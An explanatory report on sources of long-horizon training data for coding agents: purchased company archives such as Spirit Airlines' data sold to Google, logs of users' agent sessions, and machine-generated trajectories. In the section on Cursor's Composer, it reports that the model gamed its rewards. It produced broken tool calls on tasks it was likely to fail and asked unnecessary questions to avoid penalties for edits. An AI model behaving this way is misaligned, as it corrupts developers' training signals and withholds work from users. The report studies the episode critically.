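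If every project took 61 commits, as the billing project did, Spirit's code history would cover about 6,100 projects, at around $1,600 each. That is about one twenty-fifth of the $40,000 it might cost to record a new project, and it would be lower still if part of the purchase price were assigned to the emails and other files. But many of the commits are surely small repairs that belong to no long project. Google also has to pay to remove personal information, and nobody interviewed the engineers about their reasons.

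The Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, the union for Spirit's cabin crew, found the planned auction in the bankruptcy papers and objected in court. The contract included protections for "consumers", but much of the data concerned employees, including payroll records, tax forms and personnel records going back to 1986. The union argued that this information was more confidential than the customer data but less protected (Hong, 2026, *‘Adding insult to injury’*). Sara Nelson, the union's president, pointed out that Spirit still owed flight attendants money for unused vacation and sick leave.

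The union asked the court to exclude flight attendants' data from the sale or to require independent screening for confidential information, as Captain Compliance's *Former Airline Employees Concerned About Personal Data After Google’s Purchase* explains. It didn't try to stop the sale altogether. Excluding the data would have removed any email, chat or file involving flight attendants, and with them much of the record of how the airline worked.

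The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, filed a brief supporting the union. Two of its lawyers warned in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly* (Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026) that messages could reveal who had organized against management or discussed an illness. They also objected that Google alone would choose the firm that removed personal information, and that employees couldn't enforce Google's promises under contract law. In October about 120 members of Congress raised concerns. A court-appointed privacy ombudsman nevertheless recommended approval, provided that the sale excluded passengers' personal information.

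The union withdrew its objection on November 9 after Google accepted new terms. Spirit would hold back health data, drug and alcohol test results, disciplinary and safety records, and identity documents. An outside firm would remove personal information from the remaining data, and an independent reviewer, chosen in consultation with the unions, would then check it. Google agreed to keep the data confidential in a secure environment and not to try to identify anyone, according to *Google agrees to additional privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale* (Shepardson, 2026). Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on November 17 and found that the procedures for preparing the data complied with data protection law, according to *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026).

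Experts had told Law360 that the case raised new legal questions (*Union In Uncharted Territory With Spirit Data Deal Objection*). Because the two sides settled, the judge didn't have to decide whether employees can block such a sale. Workers without a union would have had nobody to negotiate these terms.

### Who can give permission

A company can own an archive without having the right to sell everything in it. If the billing company put its archive up for sale, the files would include customers' invoices, messages from the supplier of the new database, and code written by a freelance programmer.

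Confidentiality agreements are the most direct obstacle to selling these records. They typically forbid a company to disclose another party's information or to use it for anything except the agreed work. Only the other party can waive the restriction, so a billing company might need permission from hundreds of customers. A bankrupt seller risks less by breaking these agreements than a healthy one, because it has little money left to pay damages.

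Similarly, a law firm can't sell a client's files as training data for a legal agent, because the right to professional secrecy belongs to the client. A company can choose to give up the confidentiality of its own exchanges with its lawyers. In the United States, a bankruptcy trustee can do so on the company's behalf, as the Supreme Court held in 1985 in *CFTC v. Weintraub*.

Trade-secret law applies even where nobody has signed an agreement. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. People may not acquire, disclose or use a trade secret without the owner's consent if they know, or should know, that they have no right to it. The billing company could sell its own secrets but not the database supplier's.

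A company that is still in business would also take a risk by selling its own secrets. A model trained on its pricing methods might help a competitor, and a secret that becomes widely known loses its legal protection. This may be why so many sellers are companies that have closed, although companies still in business could be tempted by the high fees in the brokers' emails.

Copyright law forbids copying ordinary emails and chat messages, as well as code, without permission. In the United States, an employer usually owns the copyright in what its employees write at work. Freelance programmers keep the copyright in their work unless a written contract transfers it, and customers own the copyright in the messages they send. Training a model requires copying all of this text. However, copyright doesn't protect ideas, so a model can lawfully be trained to apply a lesson found in the archive,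 such as that engineers should ask who uses a system before switching it off.

American buyers may not need every writer's permission, because the doctrine of fair use allows some copying without it. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge ruled that training a model on lawfully purchased books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. A buyer of archives could cite the ruling on purchased books. But those books were already published, and courts have traditionally protected unpublished writing more strongly.

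A buyer can agree to bear some of this risk. According to Lowenthal and Black, another party besides the unions objected to the Spirit sale, arguing that it improperly included that party's intellectual property. Under the contract, Google took the data "as is", with no guarantee against such claims, and gave up any right to complain to Spirit if using the data infringed someone else's rights.

Data protection law is stricter in Europe than in the United States. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, including their work emails. A company can collect this information only for a stated purpose, can't later use it in ways incompatible with that purpose, and needs a legal basis for each use. The billing company collected its engineer's messages to run its business, and training another company's model is a very different purpose.

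Under the GDPR, an employer can't consent on behalf of its staff. Each employee could consent, but regulators doubt that employees are free to refuse a request from their employer. Many emails also mention outsiders who haven't been asked for consent. PPC Land reports that in July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded that consent will most probably not work for collecting data on the scale that training requires. A company could instead claim a "legitimate interest", which requires it to show that it needs the data and that its interest outweighs those of the people concerned.

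The law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa told MIT Technology Review that no US federal law bars employers from selling workers' data. Most state privacy laws exclude workers, according to Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, although California's has covered employees since 2023. The privacy rules in US bankruptcy law protect information that people give a company to obtain a product or service, which doesn't include an employee's email.

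Customers are also more likely than employees to be warned that a buyer might acquire their data. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri noted that every version of the privacy statement of 23andMe, a genetic testing company that went bankrupt, had included this warning since 2007. Few customers may have read it, but Spirit's employees could hardly have expected, when they took their jobs, that a buyer might acquire their data. Ajunwa argues that employers should have to obtain express consent.

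Software suppliers' contracts can also restrict data exports. Since May 2025, the workplace chat service Slack has barred connected outside programs from exporting messages in bulk or using them to train large language models. Only Slack can waive these terms. Customers can still use Slack's own export function, but it may cover only public channels unless they have a more expensive plan or special approval. Private messages, where people are perhaps most honest about a failing project, are therefore harder to obtain.

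A proposed law in Washington state, the Worker Data Privacy Act, would go further than any of these rules. It would forbid employers to sell workplace records even after removing personal information, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*. Mary Fosse, its sponsor, says employers can currently treat workers' messages "like scrap metal they can sell to AI labs". The bill's chances of passing are hard to judge. More than 20 states have adopted privacy laws modeled on a bill that Washington legislators first introduced in 2019, but Washington itself had not passed one by August 2026, according to Kaste (2026), in *Washington state pioneered a privacy model for the nation*.

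### Whether removing names is enough

De-identification means removing or changing information that could reveal who a record is about. Google has said it has no interest in personal information and will receive only de-identified records. A separate firm prepares the data first.

The original Spirit contract required this firm to preserve "referential integrity across the data set", which meant giving each employee the same code name in emails, tickets and code history. Without these links, a buyer couldn't reassemble a project from its parts. But the union argued that the links might let someone reconstruct information about individuals or small groups (ch-aviation, 2026).

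The billing project shows the difficulty. Suppose the engineer had explained the change of plan in a chat message.

| Treatment | The message afterwards | What a model could learn | Who might still recognize the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Maria in finance says the Hotel Aurora pays at night, so we can't switch billing off on the 14th" | The reason, its source and its effect on the plan | Anyone |
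| Names deleted | "Someone in finance says a customer pays at night, so we can't switch billing off on the 14th" | The reason, but not which other messages Maria wrote | Colleagues, from the date and department |
| Same code name everywhere | "Person 31 in finance says Customer 8 pays at night, so we can't switch billing off on the 14th" | Nearly everything | Anyone who can identify Person 31 from another message |
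| Details removed | "A colleague mentioned a problem, so the plan has to change" | Only that plans change | Almost nobody |

The third treatment is the most useful for training on long projects, because it connects events that happened weeks apart. For the same reason, one revealing message can expose everything else a person wrote. In 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million web searches with numbers in place of users' names. Reporters found one of the users by combining her searches for local services and for people with a certain surname.

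Software also misses personal details in ordinary writing. In 2003, a US regulator published a large collection of emails from employees of Enron, an energy company that had collapsed. Ten years later, the software company Nuix helped clean a copy widely used by researchers and found more than 10,000 items that still contained private, health or financial information. Spirit's archive has 100 million emails, so even a very low error rate would leave many such items. A check by an independent reviewer should help, but nobody can read that many emails.

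Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji warn that better AI systems could infer facts about employees by combining the archive with public information. Under European guidelines from July 2026, data doesn't count as anonymous if someone could draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person from it, even without finding that person's record. An archive detailed enough to show how one engineer ran a project would have trouble meeting that standard, and if it failed, the GDPR would apply in full.

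The privacy lawyer Alan Chapell pointed out that Google was buying Spirit's data as anonymous while resisting orders to share search data with rivals because, it argued, true anonymization is nearly impossible. In the European case, regulators found that Google's first proposal would have removed between 90% and 100% of unique search queries. The two situations differ, since Google would control Spirit's data but not the data it gave to rivals. Still, it is hard to make a dataset both very safe and very detailed.

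Google's promise not to identify anyone therefore matters as much as the removal of names. The August contract allowed Google to pass the data on to any number of others who accepted the same limits. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that whenever such a dataset is copied, licensed or stolen, someone finds a way to connect the separate pieces of information.

De-identification also does not protect business secrets. A buyer could remove every name from the billing archive and still learn how the company calculates its prices. Deleting those secrets would remove many of the facts that the project's decisions depended on.

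### Licenses and private models

A company can license its archive instead of selling it. The license can limit the data to one buyer or one purpose, and Mercor offered Warmly this option. But the company can't license rights it doesn't have, so the customers and the freelance programmer would still have to agree. When the license ends, the buyer can delete its copy of the archive, but there is no reliable way to remove what a trained model has learned from it.

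Licensing would work better for future projects than for past ones. The billing company could ask for permission in its next contracts with customers and freelancers, and tell employees before a project begins that it may sell the record. This would cost much less than finding hundreds of people years later. But it would take time to produce any records, and customers might demand a discount or refuse.

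A developer can also fine-tune a separate copy of a model on one company's archive and let only that company use it. Microsoft announced a service of this kind, Copilot Tuning, in 2025. The archive stays under the company's control, which avoids many of the problems of a sale. However, the company would still be using employees' data for a new purpose, and a law firm's private model might reveal one client's secrets to lawyers working for another.

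A private model also does little about the wider shortage of project records. It could learn how the billing company works, but other companies' agents would learn nothing from it. A single company may have too few long projects to teach a model how to manage them. If the billing company ran projects like this one one at a time, it would need about 18 years to produce 239 trajectories, the number that *daVinci-Agency* used.

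### How sales could change the records

If archives become valuable, employers have a reason to collect more. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji fear that the Spirit sale will encourage companies to gather as much data about their employees as possible in case they can sell it later. One person involved in the brokers' offers told WIRED that such sales will become a more common source of revenue than advertising. The employees who wrote the messages rarely benefit, because in bankruptcies the money typically goes to senior creditors and investors.

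Companies can also use these records internally. Staff are under growing pressure to communicate in ways that let AI systems collect the information, according to The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026). An engineer who did so would write down what the finance team said, which would fill one gap in the record of the billing project.

People who expect a stranger or a machine to read their messages may write less openly. They could discuss a failing design by phone, or describe it in chat as a planned experiment. The archives now for sale come mostly from people who didn't know that anyone would train a model on their words. Their messages are therefore likely to be more candid than later ones, but not having known is also the main reason they object.

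## Logs of agents at work with their users

Companies that run AI agents can save logs of real work through the harness, without buying anyone's archive. Unlike the rollouts that developers generate for training, these logs come from tasks that somebody needed done, and they often include that person's objections to the result.

### What a log contains and what it misses

A session is one conversation between a user and an agent. Its log typically contains the user's instructions and corrections, the agent's replies, and every tool call, such as a file edit or a test run, with its result. Some tools also record which changes the user accepted. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected nearly 18,000 sessions from programmers who had installed an open-source logging tool and published the logs with their code. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users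 interrupted the agent or objected to its work about half the time. The agent stopped to ask a question in about 3% of turns.

If the billing engineer had programmed with such an agent, the log would include the 11-hour trial copy and most of the search for the one-cent error, both of which code histories lose. It might also record why the first design failed, because the engineer would have had to tell the agent to stop working on it. But the engineer could have typed only "we're moving customers in batches instead", without giving a reason. The meeting with the finance team would be missing either way. Kim regards gaps like this as the main weakness of such logs.

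The logs also omit work done outside the tool. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 cases where a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 91% of these cases the log doesn't show whether anyone solved the problem, and in 27% it doesn't show the cause. When developers quietly fix the agent's code themselves, the log contains no objection, so small mistakes are probably undercounted.

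A log also ends before anyone knows whether a code change will last. Baumann and colleagues could follow the code a little further because their logging tool links sessions to commits. About 59% of the code that agents wrote reached a commit, compared with 44% in an earlier release of the dataset. Neither figure measures how much of the code was still in use a month later.

### Public collections of sessions

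The largest public collection comes from GitHub, which displays the logs of its cloud agents on public repositories. Richards, Horikawa and colleagues downloaded these logs for *AgentLogs* (2026) without recruiting volunteers, so their data includes failed runs that volunteers might not have shared. *TraceLab* (2026) describes a smaller collection whose public version omits all messages and tool results to protect privacy.

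| Collection | Conversations | Where they come from | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLogs | 363,624 | 40,565 repositories | No separate record of commits |
| SWE-chat | Nearly 18,000 | Over 700 repositories | Only developers who opted in |
| Exported chats in Tang and colleagues' study | 14,789 | 1,441 repositories | The researchers don't redistribute the raw chats |
| TraceLab | 4,265 | 43 developers | No text |

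Private collections are far larger. Richards and colleagues mention a Microsoft study of 13.5 million conversations, about 37 times as many as in AgentLogs, but Microsoft published only summary statistics.

Few sessions are easy to reuse as tasks for other agents. *SWE-Together* (2026) turned 109 of 11,260 sessions, or about 1%, into tasks that a program could run and check. The filters were strict because the tasks were for a benchmark, but many sessions change no code or depend on something that a later user can't recreate.

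### Joining sessions into a record of weeks

Single sessions are usually short, but SWE-chat averages about 25 of them per repository. A developer could try to assemble a longer record in four steps:

1. Collect all the sessions on one repository and put them in order of time.
2. Group those that worked on the same branch or pull request. AgentLogs already does this, with an average of 1.7 agent runs per task.
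3. Link the groups that refer to one another, as *daVinci-Agency* did with pull requests.
4. Add the commits, reviews and issues from between the sessions, which reveal some of the work people did by hand.

Neighboring sessions seem to be connected. Tang and colleagues found that a session with a problem was followed by another problematic one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without problems. Part of this difference may exist because some projects are harder and some developers complain more.

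Sessions are hard to join for several reasons. In AgentLogs, session records often lack the comment or instruction file that started the session. Programmers also switch between tools, so the company behind each tool may see only part of a project. A complete set of logs from a team requires every member's permission to use them for training. If each of five colleagues independently had a 60% chance of giving permission, only about 8% of such teams would leave a complete set. Joining sessions also requires knowing which ones belong to the same person or project, which creates the same privacy problem as consistent code names in a company's archive.

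### Corrections as labels

The simplest way to learn from logs is to keep the successful sessions and fine-tune a model on them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report by the team behind the Chinese model Qwen, tested this on 125,528 sessions between the company's senior engineers and a coding assistant. A language model judged from each reply whether the engineer approved of the assistant's previous work. Excluding the opening requests, 20.0% of replies were negative and only 3.5% were positive, because satisfied users mostly went straight on to their next request.

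Discarding failed sessions brought no significant gain over training on all sessions. Ignoring only the passages that users had rejected lowered the average score on three programming benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%. Giving those passages a weight of 0.8 instead of 1 raised the average to 44.4%. Even rejected work apparently contains a lot worth learning, so training on dead ends may be useful.

The Qwen team got better results by training the model away from rejected work while still letting it learn from neutral passages. For everything the assistant did in response to one request, the method computes

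r = Σₜ [log p_new(yₜ) − log p_old(yₜ)]

where p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to each token and p_old is the probability before training. Training pushes r up where the user approved and down where the user objected. This raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 54.2% with ordinary fine-tuning to 59.8%, and on an internal benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%. The model also wasted less effort on the SWE-bench tasks it still failed.

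Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without labels. Their method computes the probability of each token in the model's reply twice, the second time with the user's next message in view:

advantage = log p(yᵢ | x, o, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) − log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the conversation so far and o is the user's next message. Suppose an agent suggests switching billing off for a night, and the engineer answers that customers abroad pay at night. If adding that answer to the model's input lowers the probability of the token "night" from 0.6 to 0.1, the token's advantage is about −1.8 and training makes it less likely. After training on 14,000 ordinary chatbot conversations, an 8-billion-parameter model improved slightly on all five tests. A 4-billion-parameter model improved on some but got worse at difficult prompts, mainly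 in mathematics and coding.

The billing example also shows two limits of this approach. The engineer heard about night payments only in week two, long after choosing the first design, so a method that uses only the next message would not connect the two. The update might also teach the model to avoid a plan that would suit a company whose customers all pay during the day, instead of teaching it to ask first.

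*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines judgments of whether a step went well with more detailed corrections like these, and updates an agent while people are using it.

### Coding tools trained on live use

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trained its autocompletion model on whether users accepted or rejected suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor applied the idea to its coding agent, Composer, in 2026. In a cycle that takes about five hours, the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it again. In a comparison between versions, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell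 by 3.13%.

Those gains are small, and Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. An agent on the billing project should ask questions, but a model trained this way would ask even when it didn't need the answers, because asking avoids a penalty. Cursor changed the rewards in both cases.

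Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, report a larger gain for CodeBuddy, an autocompletion tool from the Chinese company Tencent. For each request, they treated the code that remained when the user moved on to another part of the file as the right answer. Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent's own programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The share rose by a similar amount among users outside the company.

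But this method discards the user's intermediate edits and keeps only the result, so the model still learns from finished work, in smaller pieces. The method also covers only minutes to hours of work. Dong and colleagues say that over days or weeks it becomes hard to tell which of the agent's suggestions contributed to the final code. Cursor's Composer has a similar limit, since it usually gets feedback within an hour.

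### Survival of the code as a delayed reward

A developer could wait longer and reward an agent for code that is still in use after, say, a month. This would catch mistakes that the user didn't notice at first, without anyone having to write a correction.

Agents' code can survive because nobody has checked it. When agents wrote nearly all the committed code in a session, users kept 65% of what the agents produced, compared with 56% when people and agents wrote it together. But Baumann and colleagues found about three times as many new security flaws per line in the sessions where agents wrote nearly all the code as in the sessions where the work was shared.

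Good work can also disappear. On the billing project, an agent that had cut the trial copy from 11 hours to 7 would get no reward, because the engineer later abandoned the whole design. The mistake was in a plan that somebody else had approved. To assign the blame correctly, the developer would need to know why the code disappeared, and the logs often leave that out.

### Who may train on the logs

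AI companies' terms generally allow more training on individuals' activity than on businesses' activity. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* both distinguish personal accounts from business accounts and from the API, which developers use to build a model into their own software. GitHub makes a similar distinction for its assistant, Copilot. The row for Google gives its terms as of 2025.

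| Company | Personal accounts | Business accounts | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train on ChatGPT and Codex sessions unless the user opts out | No training by default | No training unless the customer opts in |
| Anthropic | May train on chats and Claude Code sessions if the user's setting allows it | No training by default | No training by default |
| Google | Could train on Gemini chats unless the user turned off the activity setting | No training without permission | Could train on unpaid use but not on paid use |
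| GitHub | Trains on Copilot sessions unless the user opts out, since April 24, 2026 | No training | – |

Some of these terms suit long records. Anthropic keeps data for five years if the user allows training, and for 30 days otherwise. OpenAI has a separate setting that lets it train on the full environment where its coding agent, Codex, works. That could include files that never come up in the conversation.

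But an engineer moving a company's billing system would probably use a business account, so the sessions most likely to belong to long professional projects are mostly off limits for training by default. Companies can instead use their own employees' sessions, as Qwen's developers and Tencent did. GitHub says that data from Microsoft employees has already raised Copilot's acceptance rates. An AI company whose engineers spend months on a project with its own agents could collect long records without asking any customer, although employees may object to this as they do to the sale of company archives.

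In their 2025 terms, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all barred customers from using the models' outputs to develop competing models. The billing company could therefore study its own logs but not use them to train a rival coding agent. It is less clear whether such terms restrict training on public datasets. Anthropic's models ran 56% of the sessions in AgentLogs, which anyone can download under an open license. A contract normally binds only those who agreed to it, but many companies that might train on this data are themselves Anthropic customers.

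### Whether ordinary use will close the gap

The case for waiting is that agents already take part in a growing share of real projects. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found that many new projects in its sample came almost entirely from coding agents. In SWE-chat, the share of sessions in which agents wrote virtually all the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50% in eight months. Dong and colleagues suggest that records of use could eventually matter more than pretraining on public text, because most professional problem-solving is never published. If so, the missing project records will accumulate as a by-product of a paid service.

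The main objection to these logs is that they record only the work people already entrust to agents. An engineer who doesn't trust an agent with a four-week project will give it small pieces without sharing the overall plan. The median turn in SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions lasted about 20 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. A model trained on these turns would learn to do the pieces well, but not how to divide a project into them.

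This objection is weaker for sessions that someone has joined together. Over four weeks, the engineer's requests would show the order of the work and many changes of plan, even if the agent never ran the project. People may also explain things to an agent that they would never write down for a colleague who had been at the same meeting. Logs can therefore record how people manage long projects that agents can't yet manage.

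That opportunity may not last, because agents will make more of the decisions in the logs as people hand over larger tasks. Users objected about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when it wrote less, so the logs still record human judgment. Public logs may also become scarcer. Sessions in AgentLogs peaked at about 3,000 a day in April 2026 and had fallen to about 840 by September, which may mean that programmers moved to tools whose logs only the provider can see.

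## Generating long trajectories by machine

A developer without suitable logs can have agents work on software-generated tasks and record everything they do. *daVinci-Agency* takes such tasks from chains of pull requests. Other researchers plant bugs in working programs, have agents rebuild whole programs, or base tasks on research papers. These trajectories cost far less than recordings of experts. But most developers keep only successful attempts, which are rare on long tasks.

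### From a working program to a training example

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, trained a model to repair software by planting bugs and having a stronger model fix them. Their procedure has the same steps as most later ones:

1. Find material. They chose 128 popular public repositories written in Python.
2. Build a runnable environment. An agent installed each repository and ran its tests, and a person spent about seven minutes checking the result.
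3. Create tasks. Language models rewrote functions with mistakes in them, a program made random changes such as deleting a loop, and some tasks undid an old pull request. The researchers kept a change only if it broke a test that had passed before. A language model then wrote a bug report.
4. Let a model attempt the tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the teacher, had at most 75 steps and $2 per attempt.
5. Check the results and keep the successes, which is called rejection sampling. The teacher passed the tests in 36% of 17,906 attempts. Keeping no more than three successes per task left 5,016 trajectories.
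6. Fine-tune another model, the student, on those trajectories.

Creating about 50,000 tasks cost $1,360 and took one researcher 20 hours. The tasks are small, though. The median bug affects five lines of code.

### Longer tasks from repositories, papers and earlier tasks

*From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) describes RepoFactory, a system that gives an agent a written specification of a program and has it write the whole program from scratch. The original program's tests check the result. Before any agent attempts a task, another agent revises it in up to 12 rounds to increase

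Q = A × C × S

A is 1 if the original code passes every test and an empty workspace passes none, and 0 otherwise. C measures how interconnected the program is, as the share of ordered pairs of functions in which the first can reach the second through calls. S measures size:

S = log₁₀(lines of code) + log₁₀(1 + number of outside libraries) − 2

A program of median length, 4,200 lines, with nine libraries has an S of about 2.6. The formula lets RepoFactory improve tasks without having an agent attempt each one.

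*KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has agents replicate machine learning papers. The agent reads a paper, writes the code and runs the experiments without access to the original code. A model that has seen the original code writes the scoring rubric.

In *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) started with 639 command-line tasks and made them longer. A model extends a task's known solution, updates the tests and instructions to match, and runs the result in a fresh environment. Tasks that pass become the starting points for the next round. Fifteen rounds produced 37,484 tasks at about five cents each, and the median solution grew from 67 lines in the first round to 374 in the last.

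The scores below are percentages on a benchmark close to each type of training task, before and after fine-tuning.

| Source of tasks | Tasks | Typical length | Benchmark | Before | After | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs | 50,137 | 25 steps in the student's successful attempts | SWE-bench Verified | 6.8 | 40.2 | 58.2 |
| Rebuilt repositories | 10,159 | 64 turns (median) | NL2Repo | 23.8 | 46.4 | 55.9 |
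| Replicated papers | Thousands | 733 turns and 8.9 hours in the student's attempts | PaperBench | 38.6 | 55.9 | 69.8 |
| Lengthened command-line tasks | 37,484 | Over 100 steps in successful late-round attempts | Terminal-Bench 2 | 41.2 | 47.9 | The model's own successes |

Even the longest of these attempts, at 8.9 hours, lasted only about one-eighteenth as long as the billing project. But agents work faster than people, so some of the tasks may take a person longer. For *PaperBench* (2025), Starace, Jaffe and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to replicate a few papers, and the best attempts earned about 41% of the points after 48 hours of work. Completing such a replication would therefore take most people well over a week. Writing a 4,200-line program might take as long.

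However, like those in *daVinci-Agency*, these tasks give the agent decisions that took people time to reach. A paper shows which idea worked, and a specification describes what the finished program should do.

### Why successful long attempts are rare

Suppose a task has n stages, each of which depends on the one before, and an agent completes each stage with probability p. It completes the whole task with probability pⁿ. If p is 0.9, about 12% of attempts at 20 stages succeed, but only about 0.003% of attempts at 100 stages. Even if every attempt stops at its first failure, the average number of stages the agent must attempt for each complete success is

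(1 − pⁿ) / ((1 − p) × pⁿ)

Checkpoints greatly reduce this average, to n / p. Software saves the state of the work after each completed stage, so after a failure the agent repeats only the stage that failed.

| Stages | Attempts that succeed without checkpoints | Stages attempted per success, no checkpoints | Stages attempted per success, with checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 72 | 22 |
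| 100 | 0.003% | About 376,000 | 111 |

*WEFT* (Mao, He and colleagues, 2026) used checkpoints on 11,884 tasks with a median of 20 linked stages. When the teacher model fails a stage, the software restores the files, databases and conversation, and allows up to three more tries. If each try at a stage had a 90% chance of success, 99.8% of 20-stage tasks would eventually succeed. The researchers trained student models on equal numbers of successes from checkpointing and from repeating whole attempts. The students trained on successes from checkpointing scored about two points higher on two benchmarks and almost the same on a third. This gain doesn't include the advantage of getting more successes for the same money, because both methods supplied the same number.

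Checkpoints require a correct check at every stage. In the billing project, the one-night design would probably have passed a check at the end of week one, because the engineer didn't yet know that customers paid at night. Repeating the latest stage in week two wouldn't have helped. Missed mistakes also accumulate. If 1% of accepted stages contain one, only about 37% of 100-stage trajectories are free of them.

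The accepted trajectories also omit the failed tries. A student trains on 20 stages completed in a row, which the teacher in this example manages only about once in eight attempts. A developer could instead leave the failed try in the trajectory and have the teacher repair the damage. That would use more tokens, but the student would train on examples of recovery.

### The teacher's ceiling

In the table of pipelines, every student model that had a stronger teacher still scored 9 to 18 points below that teacher. Imitation can therefore bring a cheaper model closer to the best one, but it offers little to a company that already has the best model.

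The teacher also determines which tasks appear in the training data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 58.6% of the easy planted bugs but only 17.0% of the hard ones. On the lengthened command-line tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 90% of the first-round tasks at least once in four attempts, but only 2.5% of the last-round tasks. Li and colleagues got their fine-tuning gains with trajectories from up to three rounds, so the hardest tasks did not contribute.

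A model can improve without a stronger teacher. Li and colleagues improved Qwen models using the models' own successes. A model that succeeds one time in ten can learn to do so more often, but if no model completes a month-long task, there are no successes to learn from. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, partly avoided this problem in their reinforcement learning by setting aside tasks that the model failed 16 times in a row and bringing them back once it had improved.

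Losing the hard tasks may matter less than it seems. Yang, Lieret and colleagues trained four student models, each on 500 successful repairs from a different level of difficulty. From the easiest level to the hardest, the models scored 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2%, so training on harder repairs had no clear benefit. Difficulty helped slightly with whole programs, where a student model's score rose from 30.2% to 32.9% as RepoFactory made its tasks larger while keeping the number of trajectories the same.

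### What success filtering removes

RepoFactory ran the teacher five times on each of the 10,159 tasks and kept the 10,947 trajectories that passed about half of the tests or more. These came from 5,577 tasks, so the filter removed 45% of the tasks. It probably removed large tasks more often than small ones, because the share of perfect attempts fell from 23.0% in the smallest fifth of the tasks to 13.4% in the largest fifth.

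Some developers filter more strictly. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) describes training a search agent on only the shortest correct attempt at each task, with a limit of 64,000 tokens. This rule will usually discard an attempt that goes wrong and recovers if another attempt goes smoothly. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) shows that harder mathematics problems tend to produce a wider variety of wrong answers, so the discarded attempts may also be the most varied.

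Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, tested whether failed attempts are worth keeping. They used trajectories from the planted-bug tasks, 61% of which had failed. A language model marked each step of the failed attempts as harmful or not, and the training loss became

loss = − Σₜ wₜ × log p(aₜ | everything before step t)

Here aₜ is the agent's action at step t. The weight wₜ is 0 for harmful steps and 1 for all others. Harmful steps stay in the context window, so the student can learn to respond to mistakes without learning to make them.

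| Training data | Score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 successes | 30.9% |
| 5,000 failures | 27.7% |
| Both, with every step counted | 28.5% |
| Both, ignoring harmful steps in the failures | 32.2% |

Adding the marked failures raised the score by only 1.3 points. More surprisingly, training on failures alone gave the student most of the improvement that training on successes did. By contrast, *daVinci-Agency* reports that training on unfiltered attempts roughly halved GLM-4.6's average score on five benchmarks. GLM-4.6 was already good at such tasks and was training on its own attempts, whereas Slinko and colleagues' student began at 7% and could learn a great deal even from a stronger model's failures.

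The marking model also found only 28% of the harmful steps that human labelers had identified. Better marking might therefore bring a larger gain, but it would be harder on a long project. The engineer's work on the first billing design looked reasonable for a week, so a marking model would have to read as far as the finance meeting to identify that work as a mistake.

### Invented projects and unrelated tasks

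Machine-made projects rarely change direction. Li and colleagues follow one task through all 15 rounds. In the first round, the agent has to compare two pairs of data files and save the reports. By the last, it must also repair a faulty configuration, correct the data and reconcile the totals, and the solution has grown from 10 lines to 347. But the aim is still to produce the same reports.

The rules for accepting a task contribute to this. Li and colleagues require everything the tests check to appear in the instructions or be discoverable in the workspace. This is fair to the agent, but it excludes tasks that depend on facts only a colleague knows.

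Mao and colleagues added a simulated user who reveals a task one request at a time. Student models trained only on these conversations scored 19.4% on Toolathlon-Verified, compared with 27.8% for those trained on attempts that began with complete instructions. Training on both raised the score to 32.4%, so even a simple simulated user adds something useful. But this user never changes its plan. A task builder could write a finance colleague who rejects the one-night design at stage eight, but would have to think of that surprise in advance. Kim's simulated companies would require the same.

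*Marathoner* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) made long tasks by picking five tasks at random from a large collection based on public code and giving them to an agent as one job. The agent has to keep working for hours, but a bad decision in one task does no harm in the next. By METR's reasoning, five unrelated one-day tasks still count as a one-day task. Training with these combinations raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 51.3% to 54.8%, or about three more tasks out of 89. The combinations also drew on another 15,000 tasks, so some of the gain may come from extra practice.

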